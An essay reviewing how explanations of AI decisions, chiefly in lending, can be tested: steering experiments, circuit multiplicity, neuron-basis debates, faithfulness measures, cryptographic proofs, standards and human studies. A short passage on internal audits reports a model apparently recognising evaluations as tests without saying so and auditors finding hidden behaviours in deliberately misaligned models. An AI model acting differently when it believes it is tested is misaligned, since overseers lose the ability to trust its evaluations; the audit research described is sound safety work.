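In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, tested language models on mortgage decisions. They built 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Google's Gemma-3-12B approved both groups at the same rate, but its activations differed between the groups, and the average difference grew from layer to layer until just before the end. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations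 in certain middle layers, a technique called steering, reversed nearly all the decisions the researchers were targeting. Pushing applications with White-associated names towards the Black average had much more effect than the opposite push. In another model, Qwen2.5, the opposite push had more effect.

The multiples ranged from 5 to 40, so these reversals show how the network responds to a far stronger signal than a name normally produces. They reveal a weakness that a test of outputs would miss, but they don't show that any applicant suffered discrimination, and the equal approval rates suggest there was none in these applications. Tripathy and Buckmann also had another language model rewrite the instructions to Gemma. Some versions produced a significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names, even though the instructions did not call for it. The researchers could not trace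 the racial signal to particular features.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose a bank flags an application when exactly one of two records lists the applicant as employed. One program could check that at least one record lists a job and that they don't both list one. Another could check for each of the two possible mismatches and flag the application if it finds either. Both programs would flag the same applications, but they would use different steps.

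Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on XOR, a logical rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed the rule perfectly on their own. Each had on average about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, making more than 45,000 candidate explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. When they increased the size of each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, so larger networks trained on more tasks might have proportionately fewer explanations, but the researchers couldn't test that exhaustively.

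The problem also appears in a real language model, though an old one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "After Ana and Luis had lunch, Luis handed the bill to", where the right answer is Ana. They found one circuit, then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit alone completed every test sentence correctly, and removing either one left the rest of the network performing no better than chance. The researchers conclude that such circuits are real and have causal effects, but that nobody should call any one of them *the* mechanism.

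The choice of discovery method and example sentences also affects what researchers find. In Li and Subramani's study, the circuits two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23 per cent, less than the 56 per cent overlap between the circuits one method found for two different tasks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites similar evidence for differently worded prompts. An expert choosing a method and examples therefore has much the same freedom as one choosing a reference case for SHAP.

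How much this matters depends on what the expert is asked to prove. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the pragmatic view that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it, even if other explanations would do as well. That is reasonable when an engineer wants to repair a fault. But if a bank's expert argues that the score came through a circuit for debt and so didn't depend on the applicant's postcode, a second circuit that explains the score equally well could defeat the argument.

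Interpretability methods can also find a mechanism where none exists. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They cite reports that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

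### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers don't yet agree on which parts of a network to label. In 2023, Anthropic described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and car fronts. The leading theory was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into features, and studied those instead of the neurons.

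In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretability researchers had misread their evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, and now thinks superposition was the wrong interpretation of it. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7 per cent, but it used a different model and a different measure. Cammarata warns that the new figure is rough and depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how far into the weak activations one looks.

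Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John". An expert who labelled neurons only by what activates them could therefore miss what they add to the output.

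Goodfire had reported, in the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, that keeping only about the strongest 8 per cent of the relevant neurons in one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. In a late November reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The group has yet to test the claim that most neurons have one function, and these results don't contradict it. But a complete account of one output could involve hundreds of thousands of readable parts, and somebody would still have to choose which to show a judge.

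A US court that asked whether specialists generally accept a method would find them still disagreeing about something as basic as whether to analyze neurons or autoencoder features. An expert who relied on autoencoder features in a 2024 report might have used neurons in late 2026. That wouldn't make the earlier report wrong, but its results would need to be supported by their own tests.

### Predictions from internals that have held up

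The best reason to take internal evidence seriously is that researchers can test predictions based on it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the Goodfire companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. New text written using the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers accept that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

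Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some situations as tests without saying so in its output, and other methods supported this reading. That support matters because the descriptions are generated text, like the stated reasons they might replace, and the training rewards good reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

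In some audits, the answer is known in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and agents given their tool did better than those without it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in retrained models. Developers have also begun to use such methods on real incidents. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to decompose whole networks and now often investigates why a model took unwanted actions. These successes came mostly from people with full access to the model and time to try several methods, which few defendants or borrowers have.

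### What this evidence can support in one person's case

A bank might claim that its language model can't take ethnicity into account because the application form doesn't ask for it. An expert could answer this by showing that the model's activations differ between ethnic groups and that altering this difference changes its decisions. That would justify further testing, but an applicant who was refused a loan would still have to connect it to her own case. Her expert could run the model on her application, remove the ethnic signal at its normal strength, and see whether the refusal became an approval. As a control, the expert could make equally large changes in random directions. If removing the ethnic signal reliably reversed the refusal and the random changes did not, that would be good evidence that the signal affected the decision on her application.

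If the suspected cue is a name or a single sentence, the expert can often test the same claim more easily by editing the cue and rerunning the model, which requires no theory about neurons. Internal methods are more useful when nobody can cleanly edit the cue, for instance when an applicant's ethnicity shows in the style of a long personal statement. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses internal steering to test for the effects of race and gender on synthetic judicial, credit and medical tasks, while keeping explicit references to both neutral in the prompt.

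Claims that a model did *not* use something are much harder to support. For the reasons above, stated reasoning that omits ethnicity is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. An expert's failure to find an ethnicity circuit is also weak evidence, because another search might find one, and because Tripathy and Buckmann couldn't locate specific features behind a signal they had shown could change decisions. Neither kind of evidence can yet establish that one reason fully explains a refusal.

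A bank that uses a vendor's model over the internet can change the inputs and compare the answers, but neither the bank nor an applicant's expert can switch off neurons inside it. Many lending decisions don't involve a language model at all. Tripathy and Buckmann note that it is not standard to use language models on their own to assess credit risk, and that they usually predict less well than established models from tables of financial data, although lenders may come to use them to extract information from text.

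## How can an explanation be verified?

To verify an explanation, someone has to use it to predict how the model will behave, then run the model to check the prediction. If the explanation names certain inputs, the prediction is usually about how the score changes when those inputs change. Researchers have proposed many measures of this kind, and the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

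### Three measures of faithfulness

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text classifiers in 2020, apply to explanations that name a set of inputs. Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when the tester keeps only the named inputs and blanks out the rest. A small drop is good because it suggests that the named inputs were enough to produce the score. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester blanks out only the named inputs. A large drop is good because it suggests that the score depended on them.

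Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, applies to explanations that give each input a number:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *s(x)* is the model's score for the file *x*, and *I* is a change to the file that the tester draws at random from a chosen distribution *μ*. The term *φᵀI* is the predicted drop in the score, calculated from the attributions *φ*, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is therefore the average squared error of the predictions, and a value of zero is perfect.

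Suppose a risk score starts at 0.1. It rises by 0.7 if the applicant's file shows a credit card default (A), a loan default (B) or both, and by 0.1 if the file shows a recent credit inquiry (C). An applicant with all three scores 0.9, and the bank can give her only one reason for that score.

| Reason named | Score with only that input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without that input | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
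|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, card default | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C, credit inquiry | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The card default is the better reason by sufficiency and the inquiry by comprehensiveness, and both calculations are correct. The card default nearly reproduces the score on its own, but removing it changes nothing because the loan default has the same effect. Removing the inquiry lowers the score slightly.

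Part of the trouble is that the bank can give only one reason. If it could name both A and B, sufficiency would be 0.1 and comprehensiveness 0.7, which are both good scores. But the measures can still disagree when explanations are longer. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs and three attributions for the same score, and take the top two inputs of each attribution as its stated reasons. A different attribution scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding an input never lowers its score.

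Infidelity can rank two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which inputs the tester changes. The Shapley shares in the example are 0.35 for each default and 0.1 for the inquiry, measured against a file with no defaults or inquiries. A rival explanation might give each default zero and the inquiry 0.1. If the tester removes one input at a time, the rival predicts every drop exactly and has an infidelity of zero, while the Shapley shares score about 0.08. If the tester removes both defaults together, the Shapley shares correctly predict a drop of 0.7, while the rival predicts no drop.

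The same kind of redundancy appears in real images. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested heat maps from a classifier of plant diseases on 200 pictures. When the researchers deleted the highlighted pixels first, the classifier's confidence fell more slowly than when they deleted pixels at random, which suggests that the highlighted pixels mattered less than random ones. When they instead added the highlighted pixels first to a masked picture, the maps did better than a random order. The paper attributes the conflict to signs of disease across the whole leaf, which leave plenty of evidence after a small patch is deleted, and it treats the insertion test as more informative. That is probably right for leaves, but the choice would be more credible if the researchers had made it before seeing the results.

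All of these measures share SHAP's problem with unrealistic files. Blanking out an applicant's income can sharply lower the score because the resulting file is unrealistic, whether or not income mattered to the decision. One response is to remove the inputs from the training data, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it takes a lot of computation and examines a new model rather than the one that refused the applicant.

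*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead includes the restriction in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only for a stated set of changes and within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered such changes. An ordinary credit model would fail the training condition for most deletions.

### Fixing the claim before the test

Shanklin and colleagues trace these conflicts to the ambiguity already seen in "high debt": an explanation can't be true or false until someone specifies what it claims. Here, "card default" is true if it means that the default was enough to produce the score, but false if it means that the score depended on the default. Attributions are just as ambiguous, because people read them as predictions of how the score will change, as a ranking, or as a way of picking the top few reasons.

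To make the claim definite, Shanklin and colleagues ask the tester to choose three things, which together they call a faithfulness specification:

- **Comparisons.** The tester chooses the altered files on which to run the model, and how often to use each.
- **An assessment rule.** This determines which responses count in the explanation's favour. For comprehensiveness a large drop in the score does, and for sufficiency a small one.
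- **An aggregation rule.** This combines the results into one figure, usually by averaging them. Some measures instead compute the correlation between predicted and actual changes.

They rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. This supports their view that the measures test different claims. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each already calculate exactly what their definitions require, so greater accuracy would not make them agree. By contrast, if two thermometers disagree about the temperature of a room, at least one is inaccurate, and checking them should reveal which.

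In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) drew a related distinction between evidence taken from a model and a person's interpretation of that evidence. For example, a SHAP share of 0.35 is evidence, while "the card default led to the refusal" is an interpretation. They want interpretations to be testable hypotheses with clearly defined variables.

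Shanklin and colleagues offer three kinds of grounds for choosing a specification. Explanatory grounds concern the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain. For instance, explaining why a bank refused someone rather than approving her requires comparing her with approved applicants. Institutional grounds come from the rules on what the explanation must disclose, and normative grounds come from the purpose of disclosing it.

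The example shows how much the purpose can matter. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant who wants to know what to put right gains nothing from "card default", because clearing it would leave her score at 0.9. She needs to know that she must clear both defaults. Now suppose that B is her postcode instead of a loan default, and an auditor suspects that the postcode alone was enough for a refusal. Sufficiency would confirm the suspicion, since the postcode alone gives a score of 0.8. Comprehensiveness would be zero, and an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the postcode was harmless.

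### How much is left to judgement?

Once somebody has fixed the specification, anyone who runs the model on the same files will calculate the same sufficiency for the card default, 0.1. People can still argue that sufficiency was the wrong thing to measure, but that is an argument about purposes, which a judge or regulator can follow without knowing how SHAP works. Drug trials also require a choice of what to measure, such as survival or pain, and that choice doesn't make their results a matter of opinion.

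Still, an explainer who chooses the specification, as well as the method and the reference cases, has another way to get a convenient answer. Shanklin and colleagues' grounds for choosing a specification limit that choice but don't remove it. When the researchers apply them to US loan notices, the grounds favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but conflict over how to rank factors that interact. The case study examines only the choice of comparisons and leaves the other two components for later work.

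The framework also covers only tests that compare a model's scores on different inputs, so it can't distinguish between models that reach the same scores by different steps. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the computation itself would reject this starting point, and Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that view as a possible rival. Their argument is little help in a dispute about which circuit produced an output.

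So the approach does make verification possible, but only for narrower claims than people usually want verified. A test can establish that a definite claim about the model's behaviour is true, but not that it was the claim worth making. The obvious safeguard is to fix the specification, and give reasons for it, before anyone sees the results. If those reasons leave several specifications open, the tester can report all of them. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree, because the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another.

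### Testing claims by intervention

People usually receive explanations as sentences, and a sentence can contain several claims. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of checking claims one at a time. A language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision and splits the draft into separate claims. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests, such as editing an input and rerunning the model. It marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive, and rewrites the explanation accordingly.

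The researchers tried this on programs that play Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. For example, if a draft explanation is that the program made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the checker removes the iron from the scene and sees whether the program still makes the pickaxe. To score the final explanations, the researchers had another language model use each one to predict what the program would do in five altered situations, then ran the program to check the predictions. Across 41 scenarios, 46 per cent of the predictions were right with the checking step, compared with 20 per cent for the best alternative. When the language model that wrote the draft reflected on it without testing it, 18 per cent were right.

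An ordinary language model's explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14 per cent of the predictions drawn from them were right. The figure of 46 per cent shows that rerunning the model achieved something that rereading the draft did not. It is not the share of true statements in the explanations, because the questions differed between explanations and some were easier than others.

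Kim and colleagues also found that, in the standard tests on tables of data, an evaluator who knows the subject can often guess a model's output without learning anything from the explanation. In lending, someone who expects high debt to lead to refusal will predict many refusals correctly, so an explanation of "high debt" will look faithful even if the model doesn't use debt. To avoid this, a tester needs cases in which general knowledge wouldn't predict the model's output.

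Their checker treats a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical input leaves the decision unchanged. In the example with two defaults, this rule would refute the explanation "card default", although the card default alone is enough for a refusal. The rule is reasonable, but anyone relying on the verdict should know that it tests whether an input is necessary, as comprehensiveness does.

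Interventions can also support one part of an explanation but not another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, then strengthened or weakened each feature to measure its effect. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP's importance scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.26. The correlation for the direction of the effects was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. These results would give an expert some support for saying that a feature mattered, but none for saying in which direction it changed the output.

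### Planted answers, stability, agreement and replication

Nobody knows the true explanation of most real outputs, so researchers sometimes build a model for which they do know it. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which researchers add an artificial cue to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether an explanation method ranks the cue near the top. This is the best available way to catch a method that misses cues the model relies on. But success on a model built for the test only indirectly supports an explanation of one applicant's refusal. The support is stronger if the planted cue resembles the one suspected in the real case. A method that finds an odd word in a text may still miss a postcode that acts through three correlated inputs.

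A stability test changes the input very slightly and measures how much the explanation changes. If correcting an applicant's income by a dollar changed the stated reason from "high debt" to "short credit history", neither reason would be much use to her. But the test can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Software that gave everyone the reason "high debt" would be perfectly stable, and a faithful explanation can be unstable. Many neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and where two pieces meet, the slope can change abruptly while the output barely changes, so an explanation that correctly reports the slope will change abruptly too.

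For the reasons given earlier, agreement between methods is weak evidence. Disagreement is a real conflict between them only if it remains after certain checks. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, then that they use the same reference cases and treat absent inputs alike, and finally that neither result is merely sampling noise.

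Outsiders can also repeat the whole test. Getting the same numbers with the original settings rules out invented figures and some software faults, but it also repeats any mistake in the choice of comparisons. Outsiders learn more when they choose their own comparisons. For example, a bank that has tested ten altered files should be able to predict the result for an eleventh that somebody else chooses.

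These results can stop holding when a model is retrained. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a legal language model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty didn't change the model's accuracy or its disparities between groups, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. A lender that retrains its model therefore can't assume that earlier tests of the explanations still hold, even if accuracy is unchanged. The result also means that a change in the quality of explanations doesn't reliably indicate a change in fairness.

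### Who can run which test?

The tests need very different access to the model. "Outputs" in this table means the model's scores for any files the tester chooses to submit.

| Test | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or editing inputs | Outputs | Altered files may be unrealistic, and the result depends on which ones the tester picks |
| Stability | Outputs and the explanation software | An explanation that never changes passes |
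| Agreement across methods | Outputs for LIME and KernelSHAP, weights for gradient methods | Different methods can make the same error |
| Scrambling the network | Weights | Random noise passes |
| Changing internal activations | Weights | Unnaturally strong changes can mislead |
| Removing inputs and retraining | Training data and a lot of computing | The test applies to a new model |
| Planted answer | The means to train a similar model, usually including its data | The planted cue may be unlike the real one |
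| Replication | Whatever the original tester had, plus the settings and random seeds | It can repeat the original mistakes |

The most directly useful test of the explanation for a single refusal is to edit the applicant's file and rerun the model, and this test also needs the least access. An examiner can submit files without seeing the model's weights, which weakens the argument that a vendor would have to reveal its trade secrets before anyone could check an explanation. But a refused applicant usually has only one file and one decision, perhaps without a score, and can't run any of these tests.

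### What a cryptographic proof can certify

A bank that keeps its model secret could use one model to make decisions and another that looks fairer to produce explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to rule this out. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the model's weights but matches only those weights. When it decides on an application, it sends the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows the recipient, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced the decision and that the agreed LIME procedure, applied to the same model, produced the explanation.

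The protocol also stops the bank from rerunning LIME until it gets a result it likes. The bank commits to one random number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the two numbers together determine which altered files LIME uses. With standard LIME, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to generate a proof, and the applicant needed 0.12 seconds to check it. These times are for tiny models, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six decision trees.

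A valid proof certifies that the bank followed the procedure, but not that LIME's simple model accurately represents the bank's complicated one. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a bank could train its model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations, and every proof would still be valid. A proof also wouldn't reveal that the debt on the file belongs to somebody else, because it covers the calculation and not the accuracy of its inputs.

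Even so, this would help applicants. Without a proof, they could look for inconsistencies among many decisions and explanations, but Yadav and colleagues consider that infeasible for individual customers and object that it puts the whole burden of checking on them. The method would be more useful if banks applied it to claims that are easier to interpret than a LIME coefficient. For example, a bank could prove to an applicant that the committed model would have approved the same file with $4,000 less debt.

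### What official standards require

In a 2021 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for explainable AI systems. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand the explanation, the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. A clear but completely false explanation can satisfy the first two principles. Only the third, which the report calls explanation accuracy, requires the explanation to be faithful.

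The report sets no pass mark for this principle. It lists tests that researchers have used, including several of those above, and deliberately leaves the choice of measure flexible because a brief explanation for a layperson has to omit details that an expert would need. This flexibility is sensible, but it lets a vendor claim to follow the principle after running a single test of its own choosing.

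The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, in September 2025. The draft from earlier that year describes explainability methods and gives guidance on where they apply. It includes a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, but guidance of this kind is unlikely to set a numerical threshold.

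In the ISO/IEC standard, a rationale identifies what actually affected the system's decision. A justification is information that would be enough to choose the decision, whether or not it affected the system. The standard counts a clear statement of either as an explanation. A bank could therefore give a good justification for refusing a loan and call it an explanation under the standard, without telling the applicant anything about why the model refused her. Anyone who cites the standard should say whether they are offering a rationale or a justification.

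Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist is more specific, though it is a proposal that no standards body has adopted. Researchers using it would report at least one measure of faithfulness, one of stability and one check that the explanation depends on the model. As an illustration, Sarpong and Commey fill it in for a credit model that predicts the probability of default, and give an infidelity of 0.012. The square root of that figure is about 0.11, so the attributions are typically off by about 11 percentage points when predicting a change in default risk. Whether this error is acceptable depends on how close the applicant was to the cut-off, so a tolerance that the tester sets in advance for each case would make more sense than a single pass mark for all cases.

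### A minimum record for one explanation

Someone who wants to check a particular explanation needs enough information to repeat the test and to criticise it. Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers most of what is needed about the method. Adding the specification and the details of the individual case gives a short record:

- **The claim**, in words that could turn out to be false. "The two defaults together made the difference between approval and refusal" will do, and "credit history was a key factor" will not.
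- **The model and the output.** This includes the exact version, some means of showing that it is the version that made the decision, the score it gave and the cut-off.
- **The input**, exactly as the model received it, including anything the bank or its software added to the application.
- **The explanation method**, with its reference cases, its treatment of absent inputs, its software version, its number of samples and its random seeds.
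- **The specification**, consisting of the comparisons, the assessment rule, the aggregation rule and the tolerance, with the reasons for choosing them and evidence that the tester did so before running the test.
- **All the results**, failures and inconclusive runs included, with the score for every altered file and the result for a randomly chosen explanation as a baseline.
- **Known weaknesses**, such as strongly correlated inputs or altered files unlike anything in the training data.
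- **A way to rerun the model**, either directly or through an examiner who has access to it.

For the applicant with two defaults, the record would mainly show that she scored 0.9 against a cut-off of 0.5, that removing either default alone left her score unchanged, and that removing both lowered it to 0.2. The claim about the two defaults is therefore true, and a third party could confirm it with four runs of the model. Running the other four combinations of the three inputs would reveal anything the bank had left out. A model with twenty such inputs has more than a million combinations, so nobody will run them all, and the record has to show which ones the bank tried and why.

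## Can the people who receive an explanation tell whether it is sound?

Judges, doctors and borrowers usually get only the explanation, without a record like the one just described. The usual argument for giving it to them is that they will discount it if it looks doubtful. Jury instructions and written warnings to sentencing judges rest on the same assumption. The argument holds only if people can notice when an explanation misdescribes the model, or at least use an accurate explanation to notice when the model is wrong. Researchers have tested both abilities.

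### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists who build models for a living a model that predicts income and one of two tools for explaining it. They built six common problems into the exercise, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. For one problem, the researchers had changed the ages of some high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

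The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. They showed about half of them explanations with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important and vice versa. People who saw these false explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the real ones. But they rated the explanations no less reasonable and the model just as ready for use. Few people in either group expressed suspicion of the data, the model or the tool.

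The survey participants could not run the model, whereas an expert witness with access to it could. The more experienced participants were also less inclined to approve a model whose explanations made no sense. Still, the participants were specialists, and the explanations they saw were almost the opposite of the truth. When something seemed wrong, they tended to doubt the model rather than the explanation, so a false explanation could also discredit a good model.

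### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues published a randomized experiment in *JAMA* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The participants read short cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

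According to The Hospitalist, clinicians saw the first two cases without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a reasonably accurate model, and three used models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations, which were saliency maps of the X-ray, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

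Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

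With the biased models, clinicians who saw the maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have helped a little or not at all. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have warned clinicians of the bias. To benefit from that warning, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, work out that bone density was a proxy for age, and then disregard the prediction. Clinicians would still have had to take each of these steps if the maps had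 been shown to be faithful.

Results with a better model also suggest that saliency maps add little. A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a saliency map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16 per cent of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

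### When a true explanation hides a mistake

Saliency maps are hard to read, so a simpler and completely faithful explanation might do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw the weights, which fully described its calculation.

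People who saw the weights of a two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model without its weights. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Everyone who had the model's help overestimated the price. People who could see the weights, including the bathroom figure that caused the error, stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't.

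Later experiments point to information overload. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, showing the weights did almost no harm. A lender or hospital might therefore gain more from flagging unusual cases than from displaying the model's reasons.

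An explanation can also make people more likely to agree with the model, whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for those who also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the answer.

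Overall accuracy was similar because the highlights made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations of the model's answers to the admission test did the same. The exception was book reviews, where the highlights improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught participants to rely on the model less.

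This pattern makes favourable results from other studies harder to interpret. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting loan defaults in which explanations and predictions together closed about 68 per cent of the gap between unaided people and the model. The participants would have done better by copying the model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so they could not observe the effect of explanations when the advice is wrong.

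Explanations don't always make people more credulous. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of how laypeople understand radiology reports, participants who would have been wrong on their own moved to the right answer after they saw explanations of the AI's wrong predictions. The researchers think the explanations led people to reflect on their own judgments. But a court or hospital can't assume that explanations will make people less credulous.

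### Judges and jurors

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of eight sitting US state judges in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that scores a defendant's risk before trial from nine facts about age, charge and record. The researchers gave the judges realistic cases and asked them to think aloud. After each decision, they showed the judge which changes to a single fact would have changed the system's recommendation. These counterfactuals were exact, because the researchers had found them by running the system.

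At first the judges thought the defendant's record had really changed. Once they understood the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because they believed they had to decide about the actual defendant. They didn't consider what the changes revealed about the system, for instance that a recommendation might depend on one old conviction. Yacoby and colleagues then coached a second group of four judges on how to use the information, but these judges ignored it too. The researchers suspect legal training is partly responsible, since judges learn to ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what a model would have done with a different defendant.

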